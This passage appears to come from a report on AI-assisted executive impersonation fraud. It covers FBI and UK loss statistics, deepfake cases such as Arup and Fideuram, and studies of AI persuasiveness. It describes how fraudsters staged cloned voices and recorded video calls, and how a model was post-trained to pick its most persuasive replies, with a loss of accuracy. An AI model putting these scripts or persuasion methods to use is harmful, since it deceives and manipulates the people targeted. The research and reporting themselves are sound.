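In the later FinCEN sample and the British figures, fake executives account for roughly one case in eight. They took about 15% of the money British businesses lost to the two types combined. If fake executives became twice as successful and nothing else changed, that combined loss would rise by about 15%. Losses could rise by more than this if criminals also used voice clones to pose as suppliers and confirm new bank details by phone.

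The share of business email compromise (BEC) cases that involve a fake executive is only a rough guide to how much BEC depends on obedience. Some clerks who pay a fake chief executive would have paid any colleague who asked, and some supplier frauds succeed because a deceived manager tells the clerk to pay.

### Few victims mention AI

The FBI's report for 2025, published in April 2026, was the first in the series to count AI-related complaints separately, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. There are therefore no earlier figures to compare these with:

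| Crime | Complaints | Of which mention AI | Losses | Of which in complaints that mention AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEC | 24,768 | 135 (0.5%) | $3.047 billion | $30.3 million (1.0%) |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | 260 (0.8%) | $798 million | $7.1 million (0.9%) |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 (6.0%) | $8.649 billion | $632 million (7.3%) |

The average reported loss was about $224,000 for business email compromise (BEC) complaints that mentioned AI, compared with $123,000 for all BEC complaints. Only 135 complaints mentioned AI, so a few very large losses could explain the gap.

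Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses. The FBI describes AI-generated videos in which celebrities and chief executives appear to recommend fake investments, and chat tools that let scammers hold thousands of different conversations. These frauds may rely on a famous person's credibility, but nobody orders the victim to invest.

Government impersonation depends much more clearly on authority. Losses in the United States nearly doubled from $406 million in 2024 to $798 million in 2025, according to the FBI, mainly because complaints rose from 17,367 to 32,424. The average loss per complaint hardly changed, rising from about $23,400 to $24,600. AI could have helped criminals reach more people, but so could more callers. The FBI treats government impersonation as a form of call-centre fraud, and its joint operations with Indian police have led to more than 475 arrests since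 2022.

In Britain, by contrast, cases of a similar crime, in which criminals pose as police or bank staff, fell by 80%, from 29,406 in 2021 to 6,016 in 2025, although British criminals had access to much the same AI tools. UK Finance credits public campaigns and warnings that customers see while making a payment. The American figures include complaints from people who lost nothing, but that difference is unlikely to explain why they doubled while the British figures kept falling. Cheap voice cloning alone evidently doesn't determine how much of this fraud succeeds.

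### How low are the AI counts?

The FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" if it refers to artificial intelligence. Victims can't report AI use they didn't notice, so the counts are best treated as a rough minimum. Even people who are trying to spot deepfakes do little better than chance, and a victim couldn't tell that a criminal had used ChatGPT to correct an email's grammar.

If one in ten victims of AI-assisted BEC noticed the AI and mentioned it, AI played a part in about 5% of BEC complaints, or about 27% if only one in fifty did. No study has measured how often victims notice and mention AI, so the FBI's 0.5% is compatible with AI being rare in BEC or fairly common.

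The FBI reports that investment scams cost more than $8 billion, of which complaints mentioning AI account for $632 million. It says this demonstrates that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow from those numbers, because the gap would look the same if most investment scams used no AI.

The label can also include fraud committed without AI. A victim may wrongly suspect a deepfake, or may mention AI because the scammer was selling shares in a fictitious AI company. A mention of AI in a complaint therefore doesn't confirm that the scammer used it, although iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* describes the $632 million as confirmed AI-assisted fraud.

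The FBI reports $893 million in total AI-related losses, but the losses it lists by crime add up to only $799 million. Many complaints in the report have no listed crime type, which may explain the difference. Even if all of the missing $95 million came from business email compromise (BEC), AI-related complaints would account for only about 4% of BEC losses.

Only 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complained to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, according to a 2021 study cited by the FTC, the American consumer protection agency. Companies have a stronger reason to contact the FBI, which can sometimes freeze the money, but they may also want to avoid publicity. Underreporting affects the dollar totals more than the percentages, unless victims who suspect AI are more or less likely than others to report the crime.

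### Did deepfakes take $1.1 billion from American companies?

*Boards aren't ready for the AI age* (Richardson, 2026), an opinion piece in Fortune, gives a much higher figure. It says deepfake fraud took $1.1 billion from "U.S. corporate accounts" in 2025, up from $360 million in 2024. That would be 36 times the losses in BEC complaints that mention AI, and more than the FBI's figure for AI-related losses from all types of crime.

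Richardson names no source, but both numbers match Surfshark's *Facebook led in deepfake-related fraud in 2025* (2026), a study by a company that sells online privacy and security software. Richardson also says that by mid-2025 there had been four times as many incidents as in all of 2024. This closely matches an earlier Surfshark release that IT-Online reported, which counted 580 incidents in the first half of 2025.

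*How deepfake scams are reaching record levels by targeting social media users* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) correctly reports Surfshark's $1.1 billion as a worldwide figure covering victims of all kinds. About 80% of it came from fake celebrity endorsements of investments. That leaves roughly $220 million for every other kind of deepfake fraud in every country, including about $10 million from romance scams. Unless American companies were falling for the fake endorsements, they can't have lost more than a fraction of the $1.1 billion.

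Surfshark's later figures make the error even clearer. *Deepfakes cost billions as incidents hit 114 countries* (2026) puts total American losses from deepfake fraud at $705 million from 2020 to September 2026. An earlier version of the count, summarised in KnowBe4's *Deepfake Fraud Causes Billions in Losses*, attributed 43% of American losses to corporate fraud. Applying that share to the later total gives about $300 million over several years.

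The later study also raised the worldwide total for 2025 from $1.1 billion to $2.52 billion, mainly because the original data stopped in September. The last three months added $1.26 billion, while the total for the first nine months rose only to $1.26 billion.

Surfshark builds these totals from news reports, which favour spectacular cases. Its 56 incidents of corporate fraud cost $545 million, an average of nearly $10 million, which is more than 40 times the average loss in the FBI's AI-related BEC complaints. Most companies that lose $50,000 to a cloned voice never make the news, so the count misses many small frauds and a few huge ones dominate the total. More press interest in deepfakes would also raise the count, even if criminals used them no more often.

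News reports can also blame AI for losses that nobody has linked to it. Surfshark's sources include a database run by Resemble AI, a voice software company. One entry, *Reported AI Voice Cloning Contributed to Business Email Scam Losses*, attributes a $250 million rise in BEC losses during 2025 to voice cloning and deepfake video calls. The FBI's figures show a rise of about that size, but complaints that mentioned AI accounted for only $30 million of the year's losses. It is unclear whether Surfshark's total includes this entry.

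American companies' actual losses to deepfakes could still be high, since some victims never learn that a voice was fake. But $1.1 billion would equal more than a third of all BEC losses reported to the FBI, and neither Richardson nor Surfshark offers evidence that deepfake losses are that large.

### Before and after generative AI

Business email compromise (BEC) grew quickly without generative AI. Banks reported attempted thefts to FinCEN averaging $110 million a month in 2016 and $301 million a month in 2018, years before ChatGPT's release. Part of the increase may reflect better reporting, because FinCEN advised banks about BEC in 2016. Still, an equally steep rise today wouldn't by itself be evidence that AI caused it.

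No such rise has appeared in the FBI's recent figures. Reported BEC losses were $2.95 billion in 2023, $2.77 billion in 2024 and $3.05 billion in 2025, an increase of about 3% over two years in which AI tools improved a great deal. The average loss per complaint fell from about $137,000 to $123,000. Over the same period, losses from all crimes reported to the FBI's internet crime centre rose by about two-thirds, from $12.5 billion to $20.9 billion.

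These numbers are evidence that AI has not yet caused an explosion in BEC losses. AI could still have had an effect if companies and banks improved their defences at the same time. If AI doubled the number of fraudulent payments that clerks tried to send, and better controls halved the share that got through, total losses would stay the same. There is some sign that attempts are increasing. Nacha's *Business Email Compromise Attempts Rose Sharply in 2025, Report Finds* (2026) says that 74% of organisations in AFP's latest survey experienced BEC in 2025, up from 63% in 2024. BEC losses reported to the FBI rose by 10% in 2025.

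The fall in British CEO scams is similarly ambiguous. It is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the deception reading, in which better fakes always increase losses. But UK Finance suggests that payee name checks and payment warnings help to catch redirected payments, so losses could fall even if just as many employees believed the fake executive.

The British totals are also so small that one fraud the size of Arup's would have turned the sharp fall in 2025 into a record high. Arup, a British engineering firm, lost $25.6 million in the 2024 deepfake fraud, more than three times what all victims of CEO scams in Britain lost in 2025. The British series doesn't include Arup's loss because an employee in Hong Kong made the payments.

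A better estimate would come from a random sample of complaints, like the samples FinCEN draws from bank reports. Investigators could record whom the criminal claimed to be and check any surviving emails and recordings for signs of AI. The FBI's annual report does neither for business email compromise (BEC). It doesn't separate fake executives from fake suppliers, so it can't show whether AI is spreading in the frauds that depend on rank or in the others.

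## What happened in the known deepfake executive frauds?

Fraud statistics rarely show whom a criminal imitated or whether the victim had doubts. But police, companies and journalists have described a few deepfake cases, including which parts were fake, what the criminals wanted, what the target suspected and how each case ended. The most detailed account is of the Arup case, and most of it comes from the Hong Kong police.

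### Arup

In mid-January 2024, a finance employee at Arup's Hong Kong office got a message that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. It told him to carry out a secret transaction, according to the South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*. He suspected it was phishing, an early "moment of doubt" according to Global News' *Company out $35M after scammers stage video call with deepfake CFO, coworkers*.

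The supposed finance chief then invited him to a video meeting with four to six other people. He recognised some of them as staff from the head office's finance department, according to The Standard's *200m lost following CFOs order in meeting*. But everyone else on the call was fake. Police told Hong Kong Free Press that the fraudsters had found video and audio of the real people on YouTube. The fake finance chief spent most of the meeting giving instructions and ended it abruptly.

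Over about a week, the employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million ($25.6 million) to five local bank accounts, an average of about $1.7 million per transfer. The fraudsters stayed in touch with him by instant message, email and one-on-one video call. The fraud came to light only when he contacted head office, and it's unclear why he did.

The meeting was less sophisticated than it sounds. Hong Kong's security secretary told legislators in a written reply, *Combating frauds involving deepfake*, that police believed it was a recording, with no interaction between the employee and the fraudsters. The employee did introduce himself at the fraudsters' request, but a recording could have prompted that by asking and then pausing. The later one-on-one calls are harder to explain. If somebody answered his questions live, those calls used more advanced fakery than the meeting did.

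Much of this favours the compliance reading. The fraudsters didn't have to argue the employee into anything, and a fake that couldn't answer questions was good enough. Police said they posed as busy executives so that he would be reluctant to interrupt. Senior Inspector Tyler Chan added that subordinates generally may not interrupt their supervisors, according to The Standard's *HKs first deepfake video conference scam involving HK200 million*. Deference therefore kept him from asking a question, which was the easiest way to test the recording.

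But an earlier order in the finance chief's name had made the same employee suspicious. If a claim of rank were enough, the fraudsters wouldn't have needed the meeting. Superintendent Baron Chan told RTHK (2024), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, that the employee paid "because the people in the video conference looked like the real people". Of the known cases, this one is the best evidence for the deception reading, because the same person received both a crude fake and a better one.

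The comparison can't isolate the effect of the familiar faces, because the meeting also added a spoken order and a group of colleagues who raised no objection, which Tech Monitor describes as subtle peer pressure. Milgram's participants rarely continued once two apparent peers had refused, and at Arup the fraudsters controlled all the peers. The police explanation also rests largely on the account of the employee, who had just lost HK$200 million and had good reason to stress how real the faces looked rather than any fear of asking questions.

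The most plausible account combines the two readings. The faces convinced the target despite his initial doubts, and his deference kept him from checking. So the case is mainly about *a*, the chance that a target accepts the false identity, and it doesn't show anyone paying while still in doubt.

The employee had a week and 15 separate occasions to reconsider, so urgency explains less than it might seem to. A call to the real finance chief before the first transfer would have saved all the money. Asking a colleague might not have helped, because the fraudsters had also contacted other staff in Hong Kong and, as Kong reports in *Everyone looked real*, fooled more than one employee.

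Arup's security systems had little to detect. In the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025), the company's chief information officer, Rob Greig, calls the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering" and says that nobody compromised its systems. Greig later spent about 45 minutes making a live deepfake of himself with free software, but it wasn't very convincing. That may be why the criminals chose a recording, which they could polish beforehand, although it couldn't answer questions.

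The trick worked again in May 2024, when an employee of a Hong Kong trading company got a WhatsApp message from a supposed finance chief in Britain, joined a video meeting of nearly half an hour and was told to send almost HK$4 million (about $510,000). Police believed that the fraudsters had again played altered public footage. Hong Kong police recorded only three deepfake fraud cases between the start of 2023 and the end of May 2024, including the two described here.

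### Two attempts that failed

In July 2024 an executive at Ferrari received WhatsApp messages that seemed to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Ferrari Hit the Brakes on a Deepfake CEO*, the messages came from an unfamiliar number but showed a photo of Vigna in front of the Ferrari logo. They described a large acquisition, urged the executive to sign a nondisclosure agreement and said the market regulator already knew about the deal. The voice on a follow-up phone call had Vigna's southern Italian accent.

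The executive noticed that the tone was slightly off and asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier. The caller hung up.

The question worked so well partly because of who asked it. An executive who talks about books with the boss can ask such a question without accusing anybody, and can tell when the voice sounds wrong. A clerk who has never met the chief executive has no shared book to ask about. Even a personal question can fail, because criminals who had been reading Vigna's email might have known the title. The executive was also already suspicious, so the question confirmed a doubt that a less observant person might never have had.

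WPP, the British advertising group, reported a similar failed fraud in May 2024. According to the Guardian, fraudsters used a photo of its chief executive, Mark Read, to open a WhatsApp account and set up a Microsoft Teams meeting with the head of one of the group's agencies. They used a cloned voice and YouTube footage in the meeting, but typed Read's own part in the chat window. They asked the target to set up a new business, hoping to get money and personal details. WPP credited its staff's vigilance but gave few details about what made them suspicious, so it is largely unclear which cue or habit stopped the fraud.

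### Undone by a second request

The case that journalists often call the first deepfake fraud may not have involved a deepfake. In March 2019, the head of a British energy company took a call from a man he believed to be his boss at the German parent company. The caller asked him to urgently send €220,000 to a Hungarian supplier, and he did. The fraudsters called again to say the parent company had reimbursed him, then a third time to ask for another payment. By then he had noticed that the reimbursement hadn't arrived and that the call came from an Austrian number, and he refused.

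The claim that AI produced the voice comes from what the company's insurer, Euler Hermes, told the Wall Street Journal. The victim had recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his speech. Neither the insurer nor the police published a recording or a technical analysis, and a good mimic could also have fooled him. The case is decent evidence that a familiar voice can persuade a senior manager to make a payment, but it shows little about what voice cloning could do in 2019.

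A finance director in Singapore also made the first transfer but not the second. In March 2025 someone posing as her company's finance chief contacted her on WhatsApp about a restructuring. She then joined a Zoom meeting in which, according to the Singapore police, the fraudsters used deepfakes to impersonate the chief executive and other colleagues. She sent about $499,000. When the fraudsters asked for another $1.4 million the next day, she became suspicious and alerted the company's bank. Police in Singapore and Hong Kong recovered the whole sum within days.

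In both cases the fake was convincing enough to get one payment, but the same people became suspicious at the second request, even though they had no better tool for detecting it. The second request gave them something new to judge, an unusual pattern of payments. This suggests that a delay after the first transfer could be useful even when an employee has no doubts. But Arup's employee made 15 payments, so repetition doesn't reliably raise suspicion.

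### Ministers and other officials

In early 2025, callers imitating Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, and his staff asked some of the country's richest businesspeople for about €1 million each. They said the government needed the money to free kidnapped journalists and that the central bank would repay it. The former football club owner Massimo Moratti sent nearly €1 million. The money was later recovered, according to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026).

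A defence minister has no right to order a private citizen to pay a ransom, so Moratti wasn't obeying in the strict sense. Crosetto's position made the story believable, and the appeal to help the hostages persuaded Moratti to pay. The case is therefore closer to persuasion than most executive fraud is. A call to the ministry would have exposed the fraud, but a request for secrecy sounds much more reasonable in a hostage case than in a routine purchase.

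Impostors have also imitated American officials, mostly to gain access rather than money. In May 2025 the FBI warned that impostors were posing as senior officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages to get into recipients' accounts. That summer, an impostor used text and a cloned voice to pose as Secretary of State Marco Rubio on the messaging app Signal and contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. An American official told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed and weren't very sophisticated. The recipients could check with staff or through official channels, and they had no boss who would be angry if they ignored a voicemail.

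### Fideuram

The largest well-documented case of 2026 hit Fideuram, the private banking arm of Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's biggest bank. On 23 February, Fideuram's chairman received a WhatsApp message about an urgent, secret acquisition abroad from someone posing as Intesa's chief executive, Carlo Messina. *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026), which draws on a seizure decree from a Milan court, reports that the chairman noticed the number wasn't the one he had for Messina. The message's familiar tone and references convinced him anyway.

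The request was also less strange than it looks in hindsight. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) explains that the message mentioned technical problems that kept Intesa from acting directly, and that nearly €100 million was a normal amount for such a deal.

A man then phoned the chairman, posing as a senior partner at the law firm A&O Shearman. The chairman knew the partner personally and thought he recognised his voice. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that the callers had used AI to copy the partner's voice. The impostor supplied a confidentiality agreement, a forged power of attorney and eleven payment instructions on the firm's letterhead. Meanwhile, Fideuram's head of finance got a WhatsApp message in the name of his own chief executive, telling him to expect urgent and confidential transfers from the chairman. The chairman's genuine request then seemed to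 confirm the message.

The criminals therefore used the synthetic voice for the lawyer and impersonated the man with the most authority only in writing. The lawyer's voice mattered because it seemed to support the message independently. The paperwork and the warning to the head of finance also seemed independent, but the same criminals were behind all three. If the head of finance had called the chairman to check, the chairman would have confirmed the order in good faith. A message to Messina's real number, which the chairman already had, would probably have exposed the fraud before any money left.

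Fideuram sent €95.2 million in three days. Banco BPI, a Portuguese bank that had received some of it, reported the transfers as suspicious on 25 February, and internal checks then uncovered the fraud. The timing of the transfers seems to have mattered for recovery:

| Sent | Amount | Returned or frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 23 and 24 February, to Portuguese companies | €52.6 million | €13.1 million (25%) |
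| 25 February, to an account in Hong Kong | €42.6 million | €42.6 million (100%) |

The comparison can't separate the effects of speed and of which bank held the money, but it suggests that a delay of a few days can greatly increase the loss. About €39.5 million is still missing, a figure also given in La Stampa's *Banche, truffa con l'Ai*, though Reuters' sources put it at €36 million. La Stampa names Banca Ifis and a cooperative bank as other victims of AI fraud.

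The targets at Fideuram and Ferrari were both senior, and both received a WhatsApp message from an unfamiliar number about a secret acquisition, along with a nondisclosure agreement. At Ferrari, the fraudsters used a clone of the chief executive's voice to speak to someone who knew him well, and the voice gave them away. At Fideuram, the chief executive never spoke, and the fraudsters cloned someone the target had less reason to test. Perhaps they had learned from failures like the one at Ferrari, but differences between the two targets could equally explain the outcomes.

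### The $129 million indictment

On 5 November 2026, the United States unsealed charges against three men over a scheme that prosecutors say took about $129 million from companies worldwide. The US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) uses the term "super intelligence", while news reports such as ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) use "artificial intelligence". Police arrested the men in Spain and Britain between June and September, and the United States has requested their extradition. Lawyers for one of them deny the charges.

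Prosecutors say that between 2024 and 2026 the group imitated the voices or images of executives and of lawyers at major firms, according to *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). A supposed chief executive would mention a confidential deal and say that a lawyer would be in touch, and the supposed lawyer would then provide the bank details. *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* (Heaton, 2026) lists reported losses of about $11.5 million at a British technology company, $5.2 million at a Florida pet food company and nearly $5 million at a Missouri hospital system.

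Splitting the job between two voices means that the chief executive, whom the employee may know, needs to say only a few sentences. A lawyer she has never met does most of the talking, so the fraudsters don't have to imitate a familiar voice for that part. The script is older than voice cloning. Williams describes a man who received a 43-month prison sentence from an American court in 2018 for his part in a ring that posed as executives and told employees about secret takeovers.

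Heaton argues that the frauds succeeded because companies accepted a convincing voice as authorisation for a payment, rather than because the fakes were perfect. That may be right, but the prosecutors haven't named the tools or published the calls, so nobody outside the case can judge how good the fakes were. The charges suggest that AI fraud is more common than complaints indicate. If this group took a third of the $129 million in 2025, that would be about $43 million, more than the $30 million in all the BEC complaints to the FBI that year that mentioned AI.

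### The cases side by side

| Case | Reported fake | Target's doubts | What ended it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British energy company, 2019 | Parent company boss's voice, perhaps AI | After the first payment | Missing refund, foreign number | €220,000 |
| Arup, 2024 | Video of finance chief and colleagues | Before the meeting | Contact with head office | HK$200 million |
| WPP, 2024 | Cloned voice, YouTube footage | Yes, reason unclear | Staff vigilance | None |
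| Ferrari, 2024 | Chief executive's voice | Yes, about the tone | Personal question | None |
| Moratti, 2025 | Defence minister's voice | None reported | Exposure of the scheme | Nearly €1 million, recovered |
| Singapore company, 2025 | Video of chief executive and others | After the first payment | Second request | $499,000, recovered |
| Rubio, 2025 | Text and cloned voice | Unclear | Recipients didn't fall for it | None reported |
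| Fideuram, 2026 | Lawyer's voice | Noticed the wrong number | A receiving bank's warning | About €39.5 million of €95.2 million |
| American indictment, 2024–2026 | Executives' and lawyers' voices or images | Unclear | Arrests | About $129 million, alleged |

None of these cases clearly shows an employee who paid despite thinking the boss was probably fake. Such employees may be rare, or they may prefer to say they believed the boss was real. Several targets missed or explained away a warning sign, but that is different from obeying despite disbelief.

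The table can't show how often deepfakes succeed, because it includes only cases that reached the news. Arup's loss was more than 100 times the average loss in business email compromise (BEC) complaints that mentioned AI. Failed attempts are reported mainly when the target is famous and the story makes the target look good.

The evidence that AI was involved also varies a lot. An Arup spokesperson confirmed to Fortune that the criminals used "fake voices and images" (Prakash, 2024, *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm*). The claim about Fideuram's lawyer comes from unnamed sources, and the claim about the energy company comes from an insurer. A trial in the American case could provide better evidence. Recordings would show how good the voices were, and phone records could show how many companies the group called for each one that paid.

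## Is AI more persuasive than people?

In most known deepfake frauds, the criminals relied on a familiar face or voice and a story about a secret deal, and they seem to have argued little. An AI that argued well would let criminals add persuasive argument to these methods.

In an October 2023 post reproduced in University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. Lee (2023), in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, reported this as a warning because Altman added that the result might be "some very strange outcomes". Altman didn't say which humans AI would have to beat. The average person is much easier to beat than a professional persuader, and for the next two years it wasn't clear that AI could outperform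 even the average person.

### A mixed early record

Some early results favoured AI. eWeek's *'Fascinating and Terrifying': AI Wins 64% of Online Arguments Compared to Humans* describes an experiment in which people debated online against either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had details such as its opponent's age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than its opponent in 64.4% of the debates that had a clear result.

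Other studies found that AI had no advantage, or that people were more persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). With a difference that small, a random person who heard from the AI would be more persuaded than a random person who heard from a human about 50.6% of the time.

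Results varied widely between the studies behind that average, and it is weak evidence about today's AI. Several comparisons used GPT-3, and seven of the 12 tested a single written message with no chance to reply. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a conversation than through a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive.

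A newer estimate gives AI an advantage of 0.14 standard deviations. It comes from *AutoSynthesis* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026), in which a team of AI agents redid the meta-analysis from scratch. The agents mistakenly included one study that measured which messages people preferred, not which ones persuaded them. Even if the estimate is correct, it would raise the 50.6% only to about 54%.

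### Champions and canvassers

The strongest evidence comes from *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), published in June and since revised. The researchers, mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute and British universities, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, and registered their plans before collecting the data.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy, such as raising the state pension age, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with someone who tried to change their mind, typically for 14 minutes, and rated the policy again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the other party was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

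The human persuaders were skilled and had strong incentives. The 56 elite debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted on which policies everyone would argue about, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Another 87 ordinary people were selected through a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 19 professional canvassers, from a British fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers and earned £140 an hour for taking part.

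| Human persuaders | Average shift they caused | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

AI shifted opinions by about 12.9 points on average, roughly one and a half times as much as the debaters did. The 4.6-point difference measures movement along the scale, not the share of people won over. Many participants may have become only a little less sure of a view they still held.

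Even the most persuasive humans don't seem to have outperformed the AI. The researchers estimated a separate effect for each persuader in the first two experiments, and the best, a debater, still came out 4 points below the AI. Each estimate rests on only a handful of conversations, and the statistical method pulls uncertain estimates towards the average, which would understate how persuasive the best people were. But even without that adjustment, only three of 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the about 16 expected by chance.

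Practice against the AI helped the debaters only slightly, if at all. Forty-three of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them argue with the AI, see which of their earlier conversations had persuaded people, and read what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages with more facts. Their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, which could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5), and the AI in the same experiment was still 4.1 points more persuasive.

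The chat software may have exaggerated the gap between AI and human persuaders. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to stop the humans from using AI-written text, and the humans also couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A canvasser with a folder of prepared answers would have been quicker, and speed mattered a great deal.

### From 37 claims to 12

In the first experiment, the elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the AI began replying in under a second and averaged 294 words. In the second, the researchers added a version of the AI that waited about as long as a debater and wrote about as much. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with a difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

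Hackenburg and colleagues think the fast AI was more persuasive because it gave more information. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, while the slowed version made about 12. Across the human and AI groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Participants' ratings also fit this explanation. Slowing the AI cut its scores for strong arguments and for teaching people something by about 12 points each, but its scores for being enjoyable and for being understanding fell only about half as much.

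The 89% describes the averages of a small number of groups, so it doesn't show how much the number of factual claims explains why one person changes their mind and another doesn't. The groups also differed in many other ways, including message length and speed.

The debaters' own numbers suggest that something else matters too. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a rise of 54%, which implies that they went from about 3 claims to about 4.6. The slowed AI made more than twice as many and did no better. To see how large a gap we should have expected, take the cost of slowing the AI, which was 4.2 points:

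Halvings from 37 claims to 12: log₂(37 / 12) ≈ 1.6

Points lost per halving: 4.2 / 1.6 ≈ 2.6

Halvings from 12 claims to 4.6: log₂(12 / 4.6) ≈ 1.4

Expected lead of the slowed AI over the debaters: 1.4 × 2.6 ≈ 3.6 points

The AI's actual lead was zero, and the top of the confidence interval is only 1.6. Perhaps the debaters chose their facts better. Slowing the AI may also have hurt it for reasons unrelated to facts, such as people getting bored while waiting a minute and a half for 51 words. AI probably wins mainly because it makes more claims, but each human claim seems to have been more persuasive.

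### Does it matter whether the claims are true?

The total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between groups, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. If people had noticed and ignored the false claims, we would expect the number of accurate claims to be the better predictor. With so few groups, the gap could easily be noise, but it fits the results of the much larger 2025 study. In that study, Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 people and checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims.

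That study found two effective ways to make a model more persuasive. One was to tell it to concentrate on facts and evidence, which made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to tell stories or appeal to moral values helped less, and some psychological techniques made the model less persuasive than the simple instruction did.

The other was post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned from its main body of text. The researchers used tens of thousands of earlier conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the first model drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points of persuasion to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. Anyone with modest resources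 could therefore build a fairly persuasive AI without a large developer's help.

Model size mattered less than post-training. The researchers estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add 1.6 points, whereas two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart. Personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average. Personal details did sharply increase clicks in the phishing trials, but mainly because they made the message seem to come from someone with a reason to write.

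Greater persuasiveness usually came with less accuracy. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it had instructions to concentrate on facts and 78% when it had other instructions. The researchers also estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive model, instructions and training:

| | Average setting | Most persuasive setting |
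|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Inaccurate claims | 16.0% | 29.7% |

The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told one model to make up facts, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use real ones. This was a weak test, because telling the model to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But the number of false claims also didn't predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. People apparently respond to a large number of plausible claims and rarely check which ones are true.

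### Persuasion without a plan

We might expect a superhuman persuader to read people unusually well. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The persuader knows everything about the proposals, but the target knows only part of it. In the first experiment, the target was a bot that always chose the proposal that best matched its assigned preferences. The bot would pick the persuader's favourite only after learning two specific facts, and would pick a different proposal if it learned everything. The persuader therefore had to ask what the bot knew and wanted, then reveal the right facts and hold back the rest.

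The researchers compared OpenAI's model o3 with human persuaders, telling both what the target knew and preferred in some cases but not in others. The target was first a bot, then people playing assigned roles, and finally people following their own views.

| Target | Knowledge and preferences | o3 succeeded | Humans succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Bot | Shown | 65% | 22% |
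| People playing a role | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| People playing a role | Shown | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own views | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| People with their own views | Shown | 94% | 54% |

When o3 had to find out what the bot wanted, it did no better than chance. It gave the bot about twice as much information as the human persuaders did and asked fewer questions. With real people whose views were hidden, o3 asked almost no questions and still did at least as well as the human persuaders. People often volunteer what they care about, and unlike the bot, they don't switch to another option just because they have heard too much.

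The results with real people are uncertain. The 94% figure represents 17 of 18 games, and o3's leads when the target's views were hidden could be due to chance. Moore and colleagues also had to discard more than half of the games in the last experiment because the target's first choice didn't match their survey answers. Still, the failure against the bot is clear, and it fits the evidence on claims. An AI can be very persuasive without working out what a particular person believes, if it says enough.

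### From opinions to money

Changing someone's opinion of the state pension age is very different from persuading them to give away money. The fourth of the 2026 expert experiments came closer to testing the second. After a chat with either an AI or one of 18 canvassers, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023.

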